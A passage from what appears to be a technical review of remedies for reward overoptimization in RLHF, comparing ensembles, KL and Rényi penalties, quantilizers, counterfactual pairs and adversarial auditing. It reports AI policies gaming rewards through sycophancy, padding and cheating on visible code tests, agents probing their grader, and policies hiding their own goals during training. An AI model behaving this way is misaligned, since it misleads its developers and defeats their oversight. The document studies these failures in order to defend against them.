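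In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) varied the pretraining as well. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and turned each into five reward models. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data, but two reward models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining generalized better than ensembles whose members differed only in the final training stage, and both did better than single models.

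Even the more varied ensembles shared some errors, and the policies exploited those errors. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused stock answer formats. Summarizers became too wordy when trained for quality and too brief when trained for factual accuracy.

Using models from different developers does not solve the problem either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) rewarded a model with 4 billion parameters for convincing four evaluators that its solutions to school mathematics problems were right. Three came from other developers, and the fourth was the model itself. Averaging their scores made training smoother, but accuracy rose only at first, then fell while the average reward kept rising.

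Afrin and Shihab estimated that a panel of four judges from several model families provided about as much information as 1.5 independent judges. If the judges' errors have equal variance, the correlation between them is about 0.56, and a panel of similar judges, however large, would provide no more information than about 1.8 independent ones.

In a separate test, a weak model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. Averaging five judges' scores picked a correct answer for 10 percent of the problems, compared with 7.5 percent for the judge that had done best on other problems. A perfect judge would have picked one for about 37 percent. Averaging beat the average single judge by 2.8 percentage points (95 percent interval 0.3 to 5.8). It reduced the exaggeration in the winning scores more clearly than it improved the answers.

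### Keeping a second proxy for evaluation

A developer can train against one proxy and reserve a second, whose errors are independent of the first's, for measurement. This does not improve the policy, but it lets the developer see how much of the apparent gain is real.

The second proxy should have different pretraining from the first. When Eisenstein and colleagues used one reward model to pick the best answers, other reward models with the same pretraining rated those answers higher than models with different pretraining did. The gap persisted in larger models. A developer who checks a policy with a reward model that has the same pretraining as the one used in training will therefore overestimate the improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's early split-data test understated the problem for this reason.

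Unrelated judges, however, may disagree about quality. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out judges from different model families. The judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The choice of judge could therefore reverse a conclusion on the open-ended prompts.

Noise in a held-out judge also looks exactly like an error that all the other models share. If the held-out judge underrates an answer, every model in the ensemble seems to overrate it. The estimate of 1.5 independent judges relied on a held-out judge, so the true number may be somewhat higher.

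Two held-out judges A and B with independent errors can remove this distortion. For each answer, the developer calculates U − A and U − B, then takes the covariance of the two differences across answers. The judges' errors cancel on average, which leaves the variance of the proxy's error. Afrin and Shihab confirmed this in simulations, but for real mathematics problems they had 80 pairs of answers and would have needed about 100,000 for a useful guarantee.

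The second proxy also becomes less independent each time a developer uses it to make a choice. Suppose 20 saved versions of a policy are equally good and the developer keeps the one with the highest held-out score. On average, that score will be too high by 1.87 standard deviations of the measurement error. A fresh set of prompts would correct this estimate if the error came from the choice of test prompts, but not if the judge's scores for that version run too high on any prompts.

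### Penalizing uncertain outputs

Reward models that agree on familiar outputs often disagree on unfamiliar ones. Eisenstein and colleagues found that their reward models' rankings agreed less as reinforcement learning moved the policy away from its starting point, especially under a weak KL penalty. Disagreement can therefore be a sign of extrapolation, and a developer can lower the reward for outputs on which the models disagree.

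Coste and colleagues tested two ways of doing so. One takes the lowest score in the ensemble. The other subtracts a multiple of the variance between the models' scores:

reward = average score − λ · variance of the scores

The table compares these rules on three invented answers, with λ = 0.5.

| Answer | Scores from five models | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
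| Overrated by one model | 7, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.2 | 1 | −0.7 |
| Overrated by all models | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The plain average ranks the second answer above the sound one, and both cautious rules reverse this. But the third answer ranks first under every rule. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation based only on the models' scores can detect an error that all the models share. If all the models overrate padded answers by 2 points, they give the same scores that accurate models would give if padding really made answers 2 points better.

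Taking the lowest score also requires the models to use the same zero point. Training on comparisons does not set one, so one model's scores could all run high and never be the lowest. Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

In best-of-n sampling, Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimization with either cautious rule, even with noisy labels. But Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the lowest score worked worse than taking the mean, the median or the mean minus one standard deviation. In the test on 120 mathematics problems, using the lowest score or an uncertainty penalty gave only one more correct answer than using the plain average.

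These rules also penalize good answers that are unusual, and running several reward models takes more memory and computing time. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) aims to estimate the uncertainty of a single reward model instead.

### Early stopping and KL penalties

Early stopping ends training before the policy has moved too far, without changing the reward model. The developer saves the policy at intervals, has people or a held-out proxy score each version, and keeps the best one.

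The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning shows how precisely one has to time the stop. The gold reward at distance d is d(α − β log d), which peaks where log d = α/β − 1. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak is at a distance of about 20, where the gold reward is 5.0. Stopping at 15 or 26 loses only about 4 percent of that gain, but stopping at 55 loses all of it.

Early stopping needs a reliable measure of V, and it gives up any improvement that a better reward model would have allowed. It also doesn't correct regressional error, because the score at the stopping point still overstates V.

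*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) applies a similar idea to methods that steer a model as it answers. It combines a reference model with reward models and chooses their weights to maximize the gold reward on a small calibration set. For mathematics problems, an answer key can supply the gold reward. Sometimes no finite weights are best, because the gold reward keeps rising as the weights grow and the model concentrates on a single answer.

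A KL penalty builds the limit into the training objective. When Gao and colleagues varied its strength, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty had the same effect as early stopping, because it made the policy settle earlier along the same curve. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise the gold reward, so the gap between them grew. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

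Coste and colleagues obtained a similar result with a single reward model, where a KL penalty coefficient of 0.2 eliminated overoptimization but greatly reduced performance. With either cautious ensemble rule, a coefficient of 0.01 was enough and barely reduced performance. Without any penalty, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Combining the two remedies makes sense because a KL penalty limits how far the policy moves regardless of whether a particular move exploits an error in the reward model.

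Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that weakening the penalty makes the proxy's errors matter much more. At the exact optimum, overrating an answer by 1 point multiplies its probability relative to other answers by 2.7 when the penalty coefficient β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

Reinforcement learning may also use its KL budget inefficiently. In the same paper, best-of-n sampling achieved nearly the highest possible proxy score for its KL divergence on two tasks, while two common reinforcement learning algorithms scored well below that limit. A policy can therefore have a large KL divergence because of changes that barely improve its score.

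A small KL divergence is not always safe. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average proxy score within any KL limit by giving slightly more probability to extremely rare outputs with enormous scores. Preventing this requires a limit on how much more likely any single output can become.

### Quantilizers and caps on probability ratios

A quantilizer limits how strongly it optimizes a proxy. Jessica Taylor proposed the method in a paper that MIRI announced in 2015. The designer starts with a trusted distribution P over actions, such as a language model's distribution over answers before reinforcement learning. The quantilizer ranks actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction f, in proportion to their probability under P. With f = 1 percent, a simple approximation is to draw 1,000 answers from P, keep the ten with the highest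 scores and pick one at random.

The method limits expected harm because it never makes an action more than 1/f times as likely as it was under P. Let h be the harm that an action causes, which is zero or more. Then

average h under the quantilizer ≤ ( average h under P ) / f

For f = 0.1, the expected harm is at most ten times that of the trusted distribution, even if the proxy ranks the most harmful actions highest. Demski and Garrabrant apply the same bound to errors. If the average error under P is at most c, the quantilizer overestimates V by at most c/f on average. The designer doesn't need to know which actions have large errors.

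In Gans's example with three outputs, the worst output, C, has the highest proxy score and a starting probability of 2 percent. A quantilizer would give these results:

| Fraction f | Probability of C | Average V |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no optimization) | 2% | 0.743 |
| 50% | 4% | 0.88 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.80 |
| 5% | 40% | 0.70 |
| 2% | 100% | 0.40 |

At f = 50 percent, the result is slightly better than 0.862, the best result in the table for a KL penalty. But the bound does not help the designer find that value of f. Demski and Garrabrant object that f works like a dial that seems to improve performance while increasing the risk, possibly until a sudden failure. They also ask where trusted distributions come from and how a designer would estimate the average error c.

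Repeated use weakens a quantilizer's guarantee. MIRI's announcement gives the example of an agent that makes money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Suppose a crash takes six unusual trades in a row, and a trusted trader has a 10 percent chance of making each one. The trader would cause a crash once in a million attempts. A quantilizer with f = 0.1 that chooses each trade separately could make all six with certainty. If it chose the whole sequence at once, the probability would be at most one in 100,000, but the designer would need a trusted distribution over whole sequences.

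*When to use quantilization* explains that quantilizing is also the best way to raise the proxy when no output may become more than n times as likely as before. Best-of-n sampling obeys the same limit. If scores are normally distributed and n is 100, best-of-n sampling raises the average score by 2.51 standard deviations, and a quantilizer with f = 1 percent raises it by 2.67.

A cap limits the effect of heavy tails. If a score above 10,000 has a probability of one in a trillion under the trusted distribution, a quantilizer with a cap of 100 can raise this to at most one in ten billion, which is too small to affect the average noticeably. The cap does not make the proxy more accurate, though, and a flaw in half of the trusted distribution's outputs can appear in all of the quantilizer's.

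### Rényi divergence

Rényi divergence is a family of measures that includes KL divergence and a cap on probability ratios as its two extremes. For an order a greater than 1, the divergence of a policy π from the starting policy π₀ is

D_a( π ‖ π₀ ) = 1/(a − 1) · log E[ ( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )^(a − 1) ]

where E is the average over the trained policy's answers. As a approaches 1, this becomes KL divergence. As a grows without limit, it becomes the logarithm of the largest probability ratio.

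KL takes the logarithm of each ratio and then averages, so a ratio of a billion counts as only about 21. Order 2 averages the ratios before taking the logarithm, so a ratio of a billion on one answer in 1,000 adds a million to the average.

Suppose, as before, that the starting policy's scores exceed t with probability t^(−3). The table compares two policies that exploit this tail.

| Policy | Rise in average U | KL divergence | Rényi divergence of order 2 |
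|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above 10,000 once in 1,000 answers | 15 | 0.02 | 13.8 |
| Scores above 1,000,000 once in 100,000 answers | 15 | 0.0003 | 18.4 |

Making the exploit rarer and more extreme lowers the KL divergence but raises the Rényi divergence, so a policy can't use this method to stay within a limit on Rényi divergence. For order 2, a standard inequality shows that the average of any quantity can change by at most its standard deviation under π₀ times √(e^D − 1), where D is the divergence. With D = 0.02, the average U could rise by at most 0.12. The average V could change by at most 0.14 of its standard deviation, so the limit also restricts how much training can improve V.

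*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, which first appeared in April 2026, proves a similar bound on the proxy for every order above 1, for tails no heavier than about e^(−x^θ). It also derives the best policy under a Rényi limit. For order 2, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

π₀(y | x) · max( U(x, y) − t, 0 )

where the threshold t depends on the limit. Take two answers that start out equally likely and score 1 and 10 points above t. The higher-scoring one ends up 10 times as likely as the other. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, it would end up about 8,100 times as likely.

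The paper tests this on a policy with 1.5 billion parameters. To create heavy tails, it raises the magnitude of the reward model's scores to the power of 6, 8 or 10. This makes extreme scores far more extreme but keeps the answers in the same order. A larger reward model provides the gold-standard reward. With a KL penalty, the gold-standard reward rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it typically rose and leveled off.

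The experiment does not show that developers need this remedy for ordinary reward models, whose scores mostly appear light-tailed. For a given policy, Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises. Since the penalty coefficient was always 1, the higher orders imposed a stricter penalty, and some of the stability may reflect weaker optimization. Best-of-n sampling would not have needed the remedy, since it uses only the ranking of the scores. How to choose the Rényi order remains an open question.

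### Relabeling the policy's outputs

Relabeling addresses extrapolation by extending the region in which the reward model is accurate, so training can continue. The developer trains the policy for a while, collects preference labels on its new outputs, trains a new reward model on them and repeats the cycle. The other remedies for extrapolation restrict the policy or make it more cautious.

The benefit that Gao and colleagues predicted follows from their formula for reinforcement learning. Each of k equal rounds covers a distance of d/k and contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so the total is

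V = d( α − β log d + β log k )

The last term, βd log k, is the gain from relabeling. The linear term αd, which includes any regressional loss, stays the same, as we would expect if each new reward model is as noisy as the last.

If α is 1, β is 0.25 and d is 10, the formula gives these values:

| Rounds k | Gold reward V |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 10.0 |

With ten rounds, V equals the linear term αd. With more than ten, the formula would predict a gold reward above the linear term. Gao and colleagues accept that the formula must fail beyond some number of rounds. They did not test the prediction, though fresh labels did prevent the collapse in the later experiment by Wolf and colleagues.

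Relabeling costs money in every round and can correct only errors that labelers notice. If labelers prefer confident answers, right or wrong, each new reward model will learn the same preference.

### Which remedy acts on which mechanism

| Remedy | Mechanism addressed | Mechanism left alone |
|---|---|---|
| More and better labels | Regressional; extremal if the labels cover new kinds of output | Mistakes that most labelers share |
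| Shrinking scores | Regressional, especially with unequal noise | Extremal, where the noise estimates no longer hold |
| Averaging reward models | Regressional; extremal if the models extrapolate differently | Any error the models share |
| Second proxy for evaluation | Reveals regressional and extremal losses without preventing them | Any error the two proxies share |
| Penalizing uncertain outputs | Extremal, where the models disagree; regressional with unequal noise | Extremal, where the models make the same error |
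| Early stopping | Extremal | Regressional |
| KL penalty | Extremal, if the error is light-tailed | Regressional; rare, enormous errors |
| Quantilizers and ratio caps | Extremal, including rare, enormous errors | Regressional; flaws common in the trusted distribution |
| Rényi penalty | Extremal, including rare, enormous errors | Regressional; flaws common in the starting policy |
| Relabeling | Extremal | Regressional; mistakes that most labelers share |

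## Remedies for non-causal features and for exploitation

If the better of two answers is usually also the longer one, and labelers choose it for its quality, more labels of the same kind will not teach a reward model whether quality or length matters. Remedies for non-causal features therefore add comparisons that separate the features, or restrict what the reward model can use. Remedies for exploitation search for bad outputs that the proxy scores highly, or make the proxy harder to exploit.

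### Training on counterfactual pairs

A counterfactual pair consists of an answer and a rewritten version that differs in one attribute. Suppose a reward model's score is accuracy plus half of length. If accurate answers also tend to be longer, this score will fit ordinary comparisons well. But it will not fit a pair that differs only in length and is labelled a tie, so training on such pairs pushes the weight on length towards zero.

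Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use a language model to produce the extra pairs. Their method, CROME, has four steps:

1. For each question, the language model lists a few attributes that a good answer needs, such as accuracy or relevance.
2. It rewrites good answers to make them worse in one of these attributes, and bad answers to make them better in one. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.
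3. The researchers attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label them as ties. In one case, two descriptions of a Renaissance comedy appear under a question about computer interfaces.
4. They keep only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

The ties deal with the rewriter's habit of changing other features too. Neither description of the play answers the question about interfaces, so a difference in length or style should not affect the score. The developer doesn't have to know in advance which irrelevant features the reward model might use. For a tied pair whose scores differ by Δ, the training loss is

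−½ [ log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ) ]

This is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.55 when either answer scores 3 points higher.

The table shows the percent accuracy of reward models based on a 9-billion-parameter language model. RRM is an earlier method that adds comparisons with answers to other questions. RewardBench is a standard test of whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers.

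| Test | Ordinary reward model | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| RewardBench, correct answer at least 100 tokens shorter | 63.5 | 67.7 | 83.2 |
| RewardBench 2 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 63.6 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 33.8 | 37.5 | 31.9 |
| RewardBench 2, mathematics | 63.9 | 66.1 | 61.8 |

The reward model improved most on pairs where a preference for length would lead to the wrong choice, although the method was given no explicit information about length. But the method made the model slightly worse at mathematics and at checking whether responses follow precise instructions.

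CROME also improved accuracy under 21 of 23 alterations that don't change a text's meaning, such as paraphrasing it or changing its punctuation. The average gain over all 23 was 9.1 points, but four of them account for nearly three quarters of this gain, and the median was 5.6 points. Accuracy fell by 31 points when irrelevant code was appended.

CROME also improved results when the reward model was used for optimization. When each reward model was used to select the best of 32 answers, GPT-4 rated CROME's selection better in 45 percent of cases and the ordinary reward model's in 22 percent, with ties in the rest. Policies trained with CROME also had a higher length-adjusted win rate, 59.9 percent compared with 52.4 percent. Their answers were only about 4 percent shorter, so the improvement did not come from brevity.

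"Causal" here means that the language model considers an attribute important, and the method depends on that judgment. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced the model's list with five attributes that are usually irrelevant, including emoji, length and formatting, accuracy fell significantly. With a weaker language model, accuracy on RewardBench was 85.2 percent. The trained reward models did better on RewardBench than the language models that produced their training pairs, so they had not simply copied those models' judgments, although they could still share the language models' blind spots.

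### Splitting the internal representation

Another approach changes the reward model's structure. A reward model normally turns a prompt and an answer into a long list of numbers, called its internal representation, and calculates the score from all of them. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits this representation into a causal part and a non-causal part, and calculates the score from the causal part only.

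The method trains a second output to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part. Training adjusts this output's weights to improve the prediction, and adjusts the network that produces the representation in the opposite direction, to make the prediction harder. This technique, gradient reversal, removes information about preferences from the non-causal part. A further penalty limits how much information the causal part can hold. A third output has to reconstruct the original representation from both parts, so that the network doesn't discard information altogether.

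The split reward model ranked 85.6 percent of pairs correctly on unfamiliar mathematics problems, compared with 83.0 percent for a standard reward model. Policies trained with the split model solved 74.0 percent of familiar problems, compared with 67.8 percent for those trained with the standard model and 66.9 percent before reinforcement learning. Policies trained with an older method, which limits the information without splitting it, solved 48.0 percent.

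This design does not guarantee that the causal part is actually causal. Preference labels are the only training signal, and if labelers favor long answers, length predicts their choices. The training then pushes information about length out of the non-causal part and favors a score that depends on it.

The method nevertheless reduced the effect of a misleading cue that the researchers planted. They added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80 percent of the preferred answers in the training data and 20 percent of the rejected ones. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in both. On familiar kinds of prompt, the cue lowered the standard reward model's accuracy by 11.4 points and the split model's by 1.7 points. However, a fixed phrase is probably easier to isolate than length or tone.

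### When reducing one bias increases another

Correcting one bias can push the policy towards another, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. Let φ₁, φ₂ and so on be measurable features of an answer, such as its length and how confident it sounds. On a fixed evaluation set, a developer can approximate the reward model's score by a weighted sum:

U ≈ g₁φ₁ + g₂φ₂ + …

The weight gᵢ measures how much the score relies on feature i. The basic correction subtracts that feature's contribution:

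U′ = U − gᵢφᵢ

On the evaluation set, this reduces the reliance on feature i to exactly zero and leaves the other weights unchanged. But the effect on a policy depends on how the features are related in the policy's own answers.

For example, hedging takes words, so suppose that length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5 in the starting policy's answers. Let both be normally distributed with variance 1, and let the reward be a weighted sum of the two, with a weight of 1 on confidence. At the exact optimum under a KL penalty with β = 1, a feature's average changes by the sum of each weight times its covariance with that feature:

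| Weight on length | Change in length | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (biased towards length) | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0 (bias removed) | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| −1 (length penalized) | −1.5 | +1.5 |

Removing the length bias doubles the increase in confidence, and a length penalty triples it, even though the reward for confidence has not changed. Longer answers tended to be less confident, so in the biased case the reward for length partly offset the reward for confidence.

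If the two features were uncorrelated in the starting policy, removing the length bias would leave the increase in confidence at 1.0. An evaluation set collected from other models would look the same in both cases. Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four starting policies for which all the evaluation data are identical, including the true values of V. The same correction has four different outcomes:

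- V improves and no other irrelevant feature changes.
- V improves but another irrelevant feature changes too.
- Another irrelevant feature changes and V does not improve, which is bias substitution.
- V falls without any such change, which is overcorrection.

A developer cannot distinguish these outcomes using any score calculated from the evaluation set. A companion theorem states that the developer can distinguish them using data from the policies optimized before and after the correction. The theorem follows almost directly from how the outcomes are defined, which is by averages over those policies' answers. It assumes that the developer can measure V on those answers, which is often difficult.

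The main experiment applied a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, which made a policy more confident and less accurate. Between the lowest and highest settings, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and accuracy on open-ended trivia fell from 56 to 41 percent. Accuracy fell much more than confidence rose, so overconfidence may not be the only problem. The experiment used one small policy and one reward model, with four runs per setting.

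The researchers also retested two published corrections for length bias, using best-of-n sampling with five reward models. One correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 across a set of prompts. But best-of-n sampling compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts, the four most advanced reward models now tended to score short answers higher. In three of them, this bias was stronger than the original one, whether that had favored long or short answers. On school mathematics problems, all five models tended to score long answers higher after the correction, and accuracy fell by 3.6 points with one of them.

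None of 30 surveyed papers on reducing such biases reported enough evidence to rule out substitution. Five showed the true reward falling in at least one setting, counting the two corrections from the retest. Twelve others showed that the policy improved, but they did not track enough other features.

The proposed fix is to test the corrected reward model by optimizing against it, with best-of-n sampling or a short run of reinforcement learning. The developer should use at least two unrelated starting policies and measure length, confidence, flattery and correctness in the results. This test can reveal substitution only among the features the developer measures.

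Shorter answers alone therefore don't show that a length penalty has succeeded. A developer should first check whether the reward model favors length, since some recent ones already penalize it. If the model does favor length, the developer can increase the penalty gradually and stop when the policy's answers become less accurate or more overconfident. Flattery is also worth tracking. Across 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault, answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. A length penalty might therefore encourage flattery, although flattery did not change significantly in the experiment.

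### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers look for a reward model's mistakes before a policy can exploit them. They use an algorithm to search for bad outputs with high scores, then retrain the reward model to score those outputs lower.

The search needs outputs known to be bad, because a high-scoring output might simply be good. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, start from a policy trained on reversed preferences, which tends to write bad answers. At each step, the algorithm takes the policy's most probable next tokens and chooses the one that most increases the reward, with an adjustment to keep the text fluent. The result is usually a bad answer with a high score. To find good answers with low scores, they reverse the procedure and use a policy trained on the real preferences.

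The researchers apply the search to the 5 percent of training pairs that the reward model fits best, because earlier work suggests that these pairs influence the model most. They keep a new answer only if the reward model ranks it wrongly against the original answer of the opposite kind. On one dataset, the method increased the number of training pairs from 42,537 to 46,790, while RRM used 340,296.

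The retrained models were tested on answers with padding, repetition, or harmful words misspelled or written in capitals. Such changes normally reduce a reward model's accuracy. Retraining made the models 35 to 45 percent more robust on average, though slightly less robust to capitals. Accuracy on unaltered answers fell from 63.3 to 62.7 percent on one dataset and from 68.8 to 67.0 percent on the other, but each had 512 test pairs, so these drops could be due to chance.

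The labels come from the method's assumption about which policy writes good answers. If the supposedly good policy writes a bad answer, retraining will teach the reward model to score that answer highly. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest having people label the answers the search finds, and they acknowledge that it cannot find every failure.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested whether adversarially training reward models helps during reinforcement learning. Policies trained with the more robust reward models stayed closer to their starting point and gave better answers. Even the most heavily trained reward model had these benefits, although it did worse than the original on held-out comparisons, so a developer who looked only at those comparisons would have rejected it.

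### Auditing high-scoring answers

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) leave the reward model unchanged and train a separate detector. A policy called the Hacker learns to earn high scores while avoiding detection. The detector, a small network called the Auditor, takes the reward model's internal representation as input and estimates the probability A that an answer is genuine. It learns from preferred answers in the training data, which serve as examples of genuine answers, and from Hacker answers that outscore the preferred answer, which serve as examples of exploits, especially when their representation differs from the rejected answer's in an unusual way.

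The developer then trains the real policy on

U · A^γ

where γ sets the severity. With γ = 2, an answer that scores 10 keeps 8.1 points if A is 0.9 but only 0.4 if A is 0.2. The scores have to be positive, because shrinking a negative score would reward a suspicious answer.

The table gives results in percent for a policy with 8 billion parameters. Sycophancy means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and cheating means exploiting visible code tests.

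| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Cheating on code | Code correct on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1 | 44.8 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 79.2 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8 | 66.9 | 40.6 | 36.5 |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1 | 70.4 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| Auditor | 36.4 | 78.6 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

Averaging helped less than retraining or the Auditor. Beigi and colleagues say that a policy can eventually learn to exploit a retrained reward model, while the Auditor keeps checking. But the Auditor is also frozen during this stage, so a policy under stronger optimization could learn to exploit it too.

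Exploitation spread between tasks. Training a Hacker only to cheat on code raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2 to 58.7 percent. Protection also spread, though less between code and the other tasks. An Auditor trained on sycophancy reduced cheating on code from 61.3 to 48.2 percent, while one trained on code reduced it to 19.6 percent.

Both methods address policies that exploit the proxy for reward. They give little protection against a policy that has its own goal and behaves well throughout training, because it would produce no bad outputs for a search to find. The Auditor also accepts whatever people preferred in the training data, so it cannot correct mistakes that labelers share.

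### Secrecy, randomization and other defenses for metrics

Manheim recommends that people who design metrics for schools or companies use a simpler version of adversarial search, in which they imagine how others could game a metric before introducing it. If they find a weakness they can't remove, he suggests several ways to make it harder to exploit.

**Secrecy.** People can't deliberately game a metric they don't know about, though they still need to understand the goal to work towards it. Because people learn from the rewards they receive, secrecy works best when the designer uses each metric only once, as with new exam questions each year. It works poorly in reinforcement learning, where the policy receives a score for every answer and can learn what scores well without seeing the formula. Secrecy can also provoke attacks. The agents in the Hugging Face incident went to great lengths to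 learn how their grader worked.

Keeping a metric secret also limits public scrutiny. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) accepts that publishing an AI system's metrics may make them easier to game. But outsiders who can't see the metrics can't fully understand the system or check it for bias.

**Randomization.** Suppose a school examines pupils on two of ten topics and draws the topics after they have studied. A pupil who prepares only two topics has a 1 in 45 chance of being examined on exactly those two. Randomizing the weights in a score is less useful. If the score is a weighted sum of several measures and an agent maximizes only its average score, random weights have the same effect as fixed weights equal to their averages. A policy trained with random weights will learn to exploit the average score.

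Diversification, or adding more measures, can cover neglected parts of the goal. For example, a school rating based only on reading and arithmetic leaves out science, art and sport. Extra measures also make gaming harder if they require different behavior, but not if the same trick works on all of them, as when pupils cheat on every test.

**Choosing the metric afterwards.** A designer who chooses the metric after seeing what people did can ignore measures that they gamed. People may reasonably consider this unfair, and the designer could abuse the power. Manheim therefore suggests announcing the possible measures in advance and deciding only their weights afterwards, preferably leaving that decision to someone uninvolved. Choosing afterwards also delays feedback, which makes it less motivating.

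Secrecy depends most clearly on the optimizer being weaker than the designer, because a capable agent can infer the metric from small clues. Choosing the metric afterwards requires the designer to recognize gaming, so it fails if the agent can make gaming look like good work. Diversification fails once the agent finds a trick that works on every measure. Randomization is partly an exception because even a much stronger agent cannot predict a fair draw. Such an agent might still interfere with the draw or find a trick that works whatever the result. Adversarial training has a similar weakness because it protects only against exploits that the search finds before the policy does.

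Manheim also suggests setting a target instead of rewarding ever higher scores. This depends less on outwitting agents, because they gain less from gaming the metric once they reach the target, although they may still cheat to reach it.

### Remedies for the wrong mechanism

Some misdirected remedies are merely useless. For example, averaging reward models that all overrate padding takes computing time and leaves the padding in place. Remedies that change the proxy can do harm by introducing a new error, as the length penalty did when it reduced accuracy.

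A remedy can help in one setting and harm in another. ODIN, an earlier method, separates a length score from a quality score inside the reward model. In tests by Beigi and colleagues, ordinary reinforcement learning lengthened an 8-billion-parameter policy's answers from 142 to 341 tokens. ODIN reduced this to 192 tokens and raised the win rate against the starting policy from 56.2 to 62.4 percent. In tests by Srivastava and colleagues, ODIN also cut the length by almost half, but the length-adjusted win rate fell from 52.4 to 41.5 percent. The tasks and models differed, so the reason is uncertain, but much of what ODIN removed in the second case may have been useful content.

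| Remedy | Mechanism addressed | Mechanism left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual pairs | Causal | Regressional; mistakes about which attributes matter |
| Splitting the representation | Causal, if training separates the features correctly | Irrelevant features that reliably predict the labels |
| Correcting or penalizing one feature | Causal, for that feature | Causal, through correlated features |
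| Adversarial training | Extremal and causal, for exploits that the search finds | Other exploits; adversarial, if a policy hides its own goal |
| Auditing high-scoring answers | Extremal and causal, for exploits like those in the Auditor's training | Mistakes that labelers share; adversarial, if a policy hides its own goal |
| Secrecy | Adversarial, until agents infer the metric | Regressional, extremal and causal |
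| Randomization | Adversarial, if gaming one measure does not help with the others | Tricks that work whatever the draw |
| Diversification | Regressional; adversarial, if the measures require different behavior | Errors and tricks common to all the measures |
| Choosing the metric afterwards | Adversarial, if the designer can recognize gaming | Regressional; gaming that looks like good work |

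## Whether the four categories overlap

A failure can fit more than one of the four categories, so a developer may not be able to tell which mechanism caused it and therefore which remedy to use. Manheim and Garrabrant write that the variants often occur together but are worth defining separately. They illustrate most of the variants with simple models, but these don't settle how to classify a failure that fits two. Majka and El-Mhamdi credit Manheim and Garrabrant with separating the cases but not with fully formalizing the problem.

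### Answer length in two categories

Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate both extremal and causal Goodhart. In their extremal example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model learns that longer is better without limit. The policy then writes answers longer than those in the data, and eventually extra length stops helping. In other experiments, they had seen policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. In their causal example, informativeness makes answers both longer and better, but the reward model rewards length itself.

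Regressional and extremal Goodhart can both affect the same answer. Suppose that answers average 300 words, and that informative content and padding vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 100 words. A reward model gives one point for every 100 words above the average. Quality, V, rises by one point for every 100 words of informative content, but readers lose patience after 700 words, so every 100 words beyond that lowers V by one point. Fewer than one ordinary answer in 400 is that long.

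| Words | Proxy U | V predicted by the shrinkage formula | Average V of ordinary answers of this length | V of an average answer padded to this length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 700 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 900 | 6 | 3 | 1 | −2 |

An average answer padded to 900 words scores 6 but is worth −2, a shortfall of 8 points. Of these, 3 come from noise in the proxy (regressional), 2 from the readers' impatience (extremal), and 3 from padding an answer instead of finding one that was already long (causal). At 500 words, the shortfall is 2 points: 1 is regressional, 1 is causal and none is extremal.

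The shares add up to the whole loss only because readers' impatience depends on length alone. If only padding made readers impatient, some of the loss would come from padding and extreme length together, and neither category alone would cover it.

### Regressional and extremal

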